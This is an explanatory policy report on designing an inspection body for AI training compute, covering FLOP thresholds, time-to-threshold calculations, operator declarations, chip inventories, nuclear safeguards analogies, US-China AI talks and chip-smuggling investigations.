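# Designing an inspection body for AI compute whose findings can trigger enforcement

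## What the inspection body would do and what exists today

An inspection body for AI compute would check whether AI developers, data-centre operators and governments obey rules on training very large AI systems. Its findings could lead to binding action, such as an order to halt a training run. AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems, and the calculations those chips perform. No such international body exists as of December 2026, but there are published designs, some early technical work on measurement, laws that cover parts of the problem, and a long record of inspections in other fields, above all nuclear and chemical weapons.

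### Training runs, chips and data centres

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, often hundreds of billions, and a training run sets their values. A computer feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes ten million billion billion operations.

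An AI chip is a processor that performs many such operations at the same time. Computing capacity is often measured in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip on sale since 2022. At best, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the number format most common in training, so a single chip would need more than 300 years for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Developers therefore connect thousands of chips with fast cables so that they can work on one model together, and house them in a data centre, a building with the electricity supply and cooling they need.

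The same chips also run the finished model when users send it requests, which is called inference. Inspection is difficult in large part because training and inference look alike from outside the building and, to some extent, in their electricity use.

An inspection body would check computing hardware because it is easier to verify than what a model can do. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose independent scientists advise the UN but do not speak for it, says that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and that current methods of looking inside a model are too weak to prove much to an outsider. Compute is necessary, because frontier models need huge amounts of it, and that amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because the hardware fills buildings and draws power. At full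 load, 20,000 H100s use about 14 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold chips, whereas nobody can withhold a published algorithm. It is also quantifiable, so a rule can specify an amount and an inspector can compare a site with it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that compute is concentrated. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a system of checks would need the consent of relatively few firms.

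Some of these advantages are more reliable than others. If better training methods reach the same result with fewer operations, more models of a given capability will fall below a fixed FLOP limit each year. A developer can rent chips in another country, beyond a national inspector's reach. Excludability allows chip supplies to be cut off as a penalty, but governments already use export controls to withhold chips from their rivals, which the Board notes makes this property contested. Compute is also only a proxy for danger, since a FLOP total measures how much training took place but indicates very little about whether the resulting model is dangerous.

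### The chain from rule to measure

Monitoring, verification and enforcement are often confused, but a body can monitor very well without ever reaching enforcement. Monitoring is collecting information, such as meter readings or lists of chips. Verification is comparing that information with a claim or a rule and reaching a judgement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines it broadly, as the ability of one party to attest to what another has done. Enforcement is what somebody with authority does about a breach. In taxation, a bank monitors by reporting a customer's interest payments, an auditor verifies by comparing them with the tax return, and a court enforces by ordering payment.

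Suppose governments have agreed to ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP unless the operator declares them and obtains approval first. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure as the point at which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Suppose also that an operator has declared a data centre with 20,000 H100-class chips. Training software typically gets around 40 per cent of a chip's top speed, so the site would perform about 8 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 in a little over 14 days. This is the site's time to threshold. An operator who reports once a month could start and finish a forbidden run between two reports.

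| Step | Who acts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Governments or a legislature | They require a declaration and approval for any run above 10^25 FLOP |
| Declaration | The operator | It reports its chips and states that in March they served customers' requests and a few small training runs |
| Measurement | The inspection body | It reads the power meters and sees the chips working in step, near full load, for 16 days |
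| Anomaly | The inspection body | It records that the readings do not fit the declaration; nobody yet knows why |
| Finding | The inspection body | After further enquiries it states that the site very probably completed an undeclared run of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Determination | A council, regulator or court (the decision body) | It decides that the run was a breach |
| Measure | The decision body | It orders a halt, a fine or a stop to chip supplies |

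The anomalous March readings could have an innocent explanation, such as a faulty meter, a stress test of new equipment, an unusually large inference job or a clerk's mistake in the declaration. The inspectors have to check such explanations before they can make a finding, and these checks should resolve many anomalies.

The step from finding to determination requires judgment even when everyone agrees on the facts. The operator might accept every meter reading and still deny a breach, arguing that two customers each carried out a run of half the size. The readings can't settle whether these count as one run or two, because that depends on what the rule means.

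Existing proposals often cover only the early part of the chain. In the scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls promising, developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power check for the notification before granting access. The board judges this technically feasible but does not address the politics. The scheme could stop a developer who needs to rent chips and has not notified anyone, but it does much less about an operator who owns the chips and makes a false declaration, as in the example.

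### What the United States and China have agreed

Officials from the US and China, the two leading AI powers, held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Later that month, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence" or SI. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what notice each side would give. The question of which incidents would count was still open in November, when The Straits Times' *What to expect from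 US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor, Stephen Wu, who wondered whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify.

Neither the dialogue nor the channel comes with verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks (2026), a security policy magazine, therefore treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than as arms control. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Such measures can grow, and the hotline eventually led to a 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals. States can also abandon them easily, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. A more basic limitation for a rule on training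 runs is that governments choose what to share over a hotline, so it doesn't provide the independent check that an inspector would.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that before the trip, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described fairly modest aims for the dialogue, chiefly exchanging good practice in testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. When TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* appeared in late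 November, neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The announcement most relevant to an inspection body came on 20 November, when Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The guardrails could in principle include a limit on training runs. The two presidents may take the matter further in December, when officials expected them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

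Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted the case for slowing AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown, and ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported the replies. Trump played the idea down and said that whoever wins AI wins. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* set Guo's complaint beside Trump's description of the warnings about AI as a "hoax" and presented the two governments as taking the same line. That is a fair reading of the politics, but Guo's quoted words do not reject slower development itself. Beijing also had a separate reason to object, because Amodei had asked Washington to keep withholding advanced chips from China.

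Trump's statements have since become less clear. At APEC he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. The same week he said on Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable AI rules for safety, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. On the day he announced the guardrails he also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", as reported in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). China's position has been more consistent but no more specific. Guo said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. A government with any of these views could still sign a rule on large training runs, but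 would not be committed to signing one.

The US and China already disagree over access to chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent defended the restrictions in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute had already asked, in the ABC News report, what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute. An inspection body whose findings could lead to chip supplies being cut off would immediately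 face the same question, because Beijing could see the penalty as an American export control under another name. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The Trump administration has turned to promises from companies, although some US states and the EU have binding laws. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of its models, and will aim to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor may well see more of a company than a foreign inspector would, but the company hires the auditor, and the accord gives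 nobody the power to order a halt.

### The design problem

Suppose the operator in the example is considering an undeclared run. Let G be what the run is worth to it, p the chance that the run leads to a finding, q the chance that a finding leads to a measure, and C the operator's loss from that measure. On a crude calculation, the threat deters the operator only if p × q × C is greater than G. If findings never lead to measures, q is zero and the threat fails to deter, however good the meters are. A state that expects to win a race can tolerate a critical report, although the operator may dislike the publicity and a government may dislike it more.

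The obvious fix is to make the consequence automatic, so that a finding stops chip deliveries the next morning. That raises q, the chance that a finding has consequences, to one, but it also lowers p, the chance that a violation leads to a finding. Inspectors and everyone with an interest in the outcome now know that the inspectors' signature alone will cost a company a billion dollars or cut off a country's supply of chips. The state concerned can threaten to withdraw its funding or refuse the next visit, and its allies can pressure the head of the inspection body. Even inspectors who resist all this will tend to ask for one more measurement before they sign.

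In an invented example, a run is worth $200 million and a measure costs $1 billion. If half of all such runs lead to findings and half of all findings lead to measures, the expected cost is $250 million, which is just enough to deter the run. If the measure becomes automatic and the resulting pressure lowers the chance of a finding to 15 per cent, the expected cost falls to $150 million, so the harsher rule deters less.

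Automatic measures also make mistakes more harmful. If the March readings came from a faulty meter and the inspectors missed it, an innocent operator loses its chips before anyone outside the inspection body has looked at the evidence. A designer can instead have the inspectors state the facts and leave the decision to a separate council, regulator or court. Much of the pressure then moves to the people who decide, and q depends on how they vote and how long they take. Delay matters because the site in the example needs only two weeks to finish another run.

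## Writing a rule that an inspector can check

The two weeks in the example depend on the wording of the rule as well as on the number of chips. If governments had set the limit at 10^26 FLOP, the same site would need almost five months to break it, and monthly visits might be enough. If they had required only a declaration, the site's operator could train any model and would break the rule only by failing to declare it.

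### Four kinds of rule

Published proposals contain four kinds of rule, usually in combination: a duty to declare, a cap on the size of training runs, a licence for each run, and a limit on the chips that may stay outside monitoring.

A duty to declare gives inspectors a document to check. They can prove a declaration incomplete by finding one burst of training it doesn't explain, but proving it complete is much harder because that requires accounting for everything the chips did.

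A cap raises the same difficulty, since compliance means that something did not happen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the entries, and the operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) are too few for a forbidden run. In the example, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. The site has 14.4 million in a 30-day month, so inspectors who verify slightly more than half of them can rule out a run that began and ended in that month. But an operator could spread the run over a year, in which the site has 175 million chip-hours, and inspectors would then have to verify 96 per cent of them.

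A licence moves much of the checking to before the run. The most detailed version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. For runs above a certain size, a developer must give inspectors supervised access to its training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list. During the run, inspectors can ask for copies of the partly trained model to check that it is the run they approved. These checks provide very good evidence, but they expose the developer's most valuable secrets.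 An operator planning a forbidden run will also not apply for a licence, so the inspection body still needs a way to find undeclared runs.

Inspectors can check a limit on unmonitored chips without knowing what the chips compute, because chips have serial numbers and can be counted. But inspectors must first find any chips that nobody declared. Scher and colleagues think states can easily find data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 may be quite difficult. Still, the other kinds of rule depend on this one, because inspectors can't read the meters at a site they don't know about.

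### Time to threshold

The size of a run is the speed of the chips multiplied by the time they work. Rearranging this gives the time a site needs to reach a limit:

time to threshold = threshold / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training software achieves. For the example site, 10^25 / (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) is 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. A limit of 10^26 gives 145 days.

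An inspector can count the chips and look up their speed but usually has to estimate the utilisation, and in a close case that estimate determines whether the site is over the limit. The example site ran for 16 days in March, which comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, over the limit, but 9.7 × 10^24 at 35 per cent, under it. The rule should therefore state what utilisation inspectors should assume when they have no better measurement.

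The rule also has to define a FLOP. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues count either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its count by switching to 8 bits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft treaty, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that definition would leave out most of the arithmetic in a modern training run.

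The formula shows how differently the MIRI draft's several limits work for small and large sites. These times assume 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Limit (FLOP) | Effect | 16 chips | 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: report, approval and monitoring | 18 days | 21 minutes |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: ban on further training of an existing model | 6 months | 3.5 hours |
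| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban on any training run | 5 years | 35 hours |
| 10^25 | Rule in the example | 50 years | 14.5 days |

In addition to these limits, the draft requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. An owner of 16 H100s could stay outside monitoring and reach 10^22 FLOP in a few weeks, but would need years to reach the banned amount. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the limit would not affect hobbyists.

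Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because they expect models built with current algorithms to become dangerous only above that amount of training compute, and because it leaves some margin for better algorithms. The limit is slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They describe their numbers as guesses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals and found that only four specify limits, with bans that begin anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The example site would need four years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

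Two of those proposals also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP per second. Inspectors can check a speed cap by counting chips, but the drafter has to specify which speed it limits. The example site would break the lower cap if it applied to top speed (2 × 10^19), but not if it applied to actual speed in training (8 × 10^18).

### What nuclear inspections offer

Nuclear inspectors have long planned their work around how long a violation takes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its safeguards agreements set the goal of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of this material. The IAEA's glossary for inspectors defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly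 enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

"Timely" depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The detection time should roughly match the conversion time, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, although the agency may accept a longer one where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material. For AI compute, the FLOP limit would correspond to the significant quantity, and the time to threshold would correspond to the conversion time.

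The IAEA bases its conversion times on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the process and has built the rest of the bomb. An inspector of data centres should likewise assume that the operator has its code, data and staff ready and gets the best plausible speed from its chips. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, the example site could perform 10^25 FLOP in less than six days.

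The agency also plans separately for abrupt diversion, where a state takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, where it takes small amounts over a long period. The operator in the example could likewise use all 20,000 chips for two weeks, or 1,000 of them for 289 days. Inspectors who only check whether the whole building is running near full load would miss the slower version.

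The analogy with plutonium fails once a violation has happened. If somebody steals plutonium, an inspector who arrives late can still weigh the stock and find 8 kilograms missing. After a forbidden training run, every chip is still in its rack, and the evidence is in the trained model and whatever records somebody kept at the time. A state can also hand back plutonium, but a trained model is a file, and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy.

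Detecting the run after it ends is therefore worth much less than detecting it halfway through. A site of 20,000 chips would be halfway through a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 after about 17 hours. The draft requires continuous verification at large sites partly for this reason, but it gives a state accused of a breach five days to explain itself, which is enough time for the site to complete three such runs.

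The FLOP limit also isn't based on a physical constant. Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the amount of compute needed for a given AI capability shrinks every year because researchers publish better methods.

### Objections to counting compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. It changes mainly because algorithms improve. According to estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026), the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP today, it will take 10^24 in about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. Small clusters would also become able to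 train it. Sixteen chips would need 50 years for that model now, but after four years of progress at the slow rate they would need about seven months. Progress can also come in jumps with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

One reply, made in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), is that restricting compute may also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to run experiments. Restrictions would help with ideas that researchers can only test on large models, but would do little about ideas that work on small ones. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training, but inspectors would then have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find out what people are working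 on, since power meters can't detect that.

The more practical reply is to lower the limit over time. Miotti's draft provides for a review at least once a year, with limits explicitly expected to fall. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, cites the EU, where the Commission can update its threshold without new legislation. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless a council approves it, and the US and China can each veto approval, so if either objects, the old, higher limit returns.

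The treaty could reverse that default with a schedule that divides the limit by three every year unless the parties agree to stop. Governments would still need an emergency power, because a factor of three is the lowest estimate. Inspectors would also have to work faster each year, because the example site's time to threshold would fall from 14.5 days to under five days after one year and about 39 hours after two.

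A second group of objections concerns compute used outside the main training run. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime attaches duties to training but not to inference. Yet a developer can often improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or generating many answers and picking the best. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once may take only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute for inference. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a little more training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, so the example site could fine-tune a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in under three and a half hours.

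Reinforcement learning falls between training and inference. The model attempts tasks many times, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the compute. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of training, but an operator could still argue that the attempts were ordinary use of the model. A rule can close this gap by stating that operations used to produce attempts count towards the run. The draft's lower limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models is a sensible way to cover fine-tuning.

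Inference has no such neat solution. Scher and colleagues hope to stop dangerous models from being trained, so that nobody has one to run. They concede that if such a model already exists, governments will have to control inference too, with more intrusive methods. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up dangerous research substantially through inference alone. Anyone who adopts the draft now would have to make that judgement again.

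Operators can also split a run across sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each that train one model together. Each centre would draw about 6 megawatts, which a state could plausibly hide, and a determined government could afford the split even if it raised the cost by 30 per cent. If the operator in the example spreads its 20,000 chips over four buildings, an inspector who applies the formula to one building gets 58 days. The four together would need about 14.5 days, or 19 if the split made training take 30 per cent longer. The calculation therefore has to cover all the chips that could work together. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a location, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same task.

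A run can also be split on paper, as when the operator in the example attributes half of it to each of two customers. Undefined terms can cause trouble, as they have in nuclear law. "Diversion" is central to deciding what counts as non-compliance, yet *Diversion and Non-Compliance* (2022) notes that the word has no specialised meaning in the field, and starts from its ordinary English sense. For AI, the rule could add up all the operations that went into one model, whoever paid for them. Two customers who trained separate models would then have made two runs, unless the second continued training the first one's model, which would make it a single run.

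These objections are stronger against a ban than against a duty to declare. If a ban starts at the wrong point, it either permits dangerous models or forbids harmless ones. A declaration limit can be set well below the point where models become dangerous, because reporting a harmless run only takes paperwork. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Compute remains easier to measure than capability, which nobody can reliably predict before training. The sensible design has a low limit for declarations and a higher one for the ban. Inspectors can then test the declared models to learn what capabilities a given amount of compute now produces, which is also how the MIRI draft would inform changes to its limits.

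### Grading breaches in advance

If a rule uses "non-compliance" for a late report, a refusal to let inspectors in, and a completed forbidden run, the decision body will settle how serious each one is only after it knows which country is involved. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* describes how Iran sought to exploit inconsistencies in how the IAEA had reported violations, including Iran's and Libya's. A state that can show another was treated more mildly can defend itself without disputing the evidence.

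The MIRI draft lists possible responses to a violation, from extra monitoring to sanctions, but doesn't match them to particular breaches. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The presumption makes sense for a secret run far above 10^24 FLOP, since proving the operator's intention could take longer than the run. But on a broad reading, it also applies to a university lab that uses 16 chips for five weeks, passes 10^22 FLOP and forgets to report it. Inspectors who know this will hesitate to record any violation by the lab.

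The evidence for a late report is a date, and the seriousness of the delay can be judged against the time to threshold. At the example site, a two-day delay is a clerical matter, but a three-week delay is long enough to hide a complete run. The rule should treat the longer delay, and repeated short delays, as more serious.

The penalty for refusing access has to exceed what a guilty operator would expect to lose by letting inspectors in. Suppose the enforcement measure for a forbidden run costs the operator $1 billion, half of all findings lead to measures, and inspectors who get inside have an 80 per cent chance of finding the run. Letting them in then costs the operator $400 million on average, so a $50 million fine would not deter it from refusing. Honest operators sometimes have reasons to object, such as protecting a customer's secrets, so the rule must also specify which objections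 are legitimate and how many hours they can delay an inspection.

A rule against forbidden runs has to allow for measurement error. If the inspectors' estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could be off by 20 per cent, the true figure is between about 0.9 and 1.3 × 10^25, and the operator can plausibly claim to have stayed under the limit. But its declaration would still be false, because it reported only a few small training runs in March. If false or missing declarations are a separate grade of breach, inspectors can establish that breach without determining the exact size of the run. If the duty to declare began at 10^24 FLOP, even the lowest estimate would be almost nine times that threshold.

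## Declarations and reporting by operators and states

Inspectors can call a declaration false only if the operator knew exactly what it had to declare. An operator that reports "a few small training runs" for March could later argue about what "small" means.

### What to declare and when

The nearest existing model is the inventory listing that nuclear facilities prepare for the IAEA. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, it records the type of material, its quantity, exact location and form (such as pellets or powder), and any changes since the last listing. Krawec's equivalent for a data centre covers the AI chips, the ordinary processors and circuit boards around them, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling. The operator would send it in confidence, as states do with their nuclear declarations.

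A rule on training runs needs more than a list of hardware. For the example site, a workable schedule might look like this:

| Declaration | Who files it | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Operator | Every three months | Type, serial number and position of every chip, including spares and broken ones |
| Transfer | Sender and receiver, separately | Within three days | Serial numbers, date, the other party |
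| Site design | Operator | Before construction and before any change | Floor plan, power supply, cooling, network links |
| Planned run | Developer | 30 days before the start | Expected FLOP, chips, dates, any existing model it builds on |
| Completed run | Developer | Within a week | Actual FLOP and reasons for any difference from the plan |
| Ownership and control | Old and new owner | Before the change takes effect | Owners, lenders with a claim on the chips, large customers |
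| Incident | Operator | Within 24 hours | Theft, fire, meter failure, broken seal |

The deadlines are based on the site's time to threshold, which is about two weeks. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider information about a state's nuclear programme, states report once a year, although Krawec notes that they can volunteer information quarterly or monthly. The example site could finish 25 forbidden runs between two yearly reports. A quarterly inventory would also be too infrequent, because an operator can change what its chips are doing within an hour. Inspectors therefore depend more on prompt notices of runs, transfers and incidents.

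The inventory should list serial numbers because an operator can fake a total by filling empty slots with broken or borrowed chips, or by moving 500 chips between two sites so that both count them. Separate notices from sender and receiver also help inspectors track chips that are in transit on the day of the count.

The declaration should include large customers because someone who can't buy chips can rent them from abroad, which the US rule of November 2026 on remote access is meant to prevent. A developer that rents the site declares the run, and the operator separately declares which customer had which chips, so neither can hide a run without the other's help. This check fails when the same company owns the site and trains the model.

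Developers will worry that details of their runs could leak, so a developer could keep its detailed logs and file only a hash, a short code calculated from them. If inspectors later ask for the logs, they can recalculate the hash and see whether anyone has changed the logs since it was filed. The hash doesn't prove that the logs were true when it was filed.

### Reporting directly or through a government

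Nuclear facilities count their material, but states declare it to the IAEA. Krawec's version for AI has companies report directly to a central authority, which is faster. If a national authority took 30 days to check and forward each notice, the example site could complete two runs in that time.

The case for reporting through a government is that it has powers an international body usually lacks, such as fining a company for a false report and comparing the report with customs and tax records. Malaysia, for instance, has required permits since July 2025 for the export and transit of advanced AI chips developed in the US, so it should have a record of every lawful departure. Even so, its trade ministry spent months examining whether the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had re-exported its chips, and in November 2026 still did not know, according to Tom's Hardware's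 *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to Chinese companies, but it denies wrongdoing.

A national authority can also come under pressure. In late summer 2025, Nvidia's general counsel telephoned the official in charge of US export controls to ask about an investigation of Megaspeed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces those controls. In the following weeks, BIS staff learned that they needed this official's approval before contacting Nvidia, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. It is unclear whether Nvidia's lawyer asked for such a requirement, and BIS says it enforces the rules by the book. But an official who can stop staff from questioning a company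 could also withhold a declaration from an international body.

Operators should therefore send each declaration to their government and to the inspection body at the same time. The government should have a few days to add comments or corrections, but should not be able to withdraw the original. If a government refuses to let its companies report abroad, the body will at least need a fixed deadline for the government to forward their declarations, shorter than the time to threshold.

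### Balancing the books

A declaration is correct if what it contains is true and complete if nothing is missing, and these call for different checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification in a similar way: inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

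Inspectors can test correctness by counting. Suppose the example site begins the year with 20,000 chips, receives 4,000, ships out 500 and scraps 200:

20,000 + 4,000 − 500 − 200 = 23,300

The inspectors count 23,180, so 120 chips are missing. How much this matters depends on the rule. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, 120 chips would take about 6.6 years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, so under the example rule the gap is a bookkeeping problem. They would take only 241 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's threshold for a ban, and less than two and a half days to reach 10^22, its threshold for reporting. If somebody has connected the missing chips elsewhere without declaring them, the cluster also breaks that draft's 16-chip limit, even if it has not been used for training.

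The missing chips could have many innocent explanations, such as repairs, unrecorded scrap or a miscount. Serial numbers help to distinguish between the possible explanations. H100 servers commonly hold eight chips each. If the 120 missing chips come from 15 complete servers, somebody probably moved working machines, but if they come from 120 different servers, failed parts are more likely.

Small gaps can add up across sites. If 20 sites each lose 120 chips, somebody could bring the 2,400 chips together and complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in four months. The inspection body should total the gaps across all sites with the same owner, and it shouldn't let an operator write off the missing chips and start the next quarter with the gap reset to zero.

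A clever operator would avoid leaving a gap by recording the 120 chips as scrap and selling them, or by keeping them listed in the inventory after they are gone and hoping that nobody looks. Inspectors can deal with false scrap claims by watching the chips being destroyed or having dead chips kept until the next visit. They can detect false inventory entries without a full count. If the operator lists 23,300 chips and 120 are missing, inspectors can pick about 580 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, which gives them a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing.

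### Finding what the books leave out

All of these figures are based on the operator's own entries. Suppose an operator received 5,000 chips, declared 4,000 and put the other 1,000 in an undeclared warehouse. The inspectors' count at the declared site could still match the books, and the hidden chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Inspectors need information from a source other than the operator to find them.

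The seller's records are probably the most useful source, and investigators already use them. US investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’ list*, and BIS agents later inspected the company on site with Singaporean police. Indirect sales are harder to trace because Nvidia sells chips to firms that build them into servers, and those firms sell to cloud companies or resellers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The chip maker's records alone are therefore not enough, and everyone who resells the chips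 should have to report too.

A case in Shanghai shows how investigators can combine records to trace chips. Bloomberg's reporters found that a Chinese company had pledged a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips as security for a loan of about $14 million, although exporting such a rack to China requires an American licence. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that they entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and identified the manufacturer, Gigabyte of Taiwan. Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*, citing Reuters, reports that Gigabyte then matched serial numbers from the Shanghai site to shipments it had made to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte said it didn't know how the equipment had got to China. The search depended on a serial number in a loan document, and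 it got no further than the first buyer. If each later owner had filed a transfer notice, investigators could have traced the rack further.

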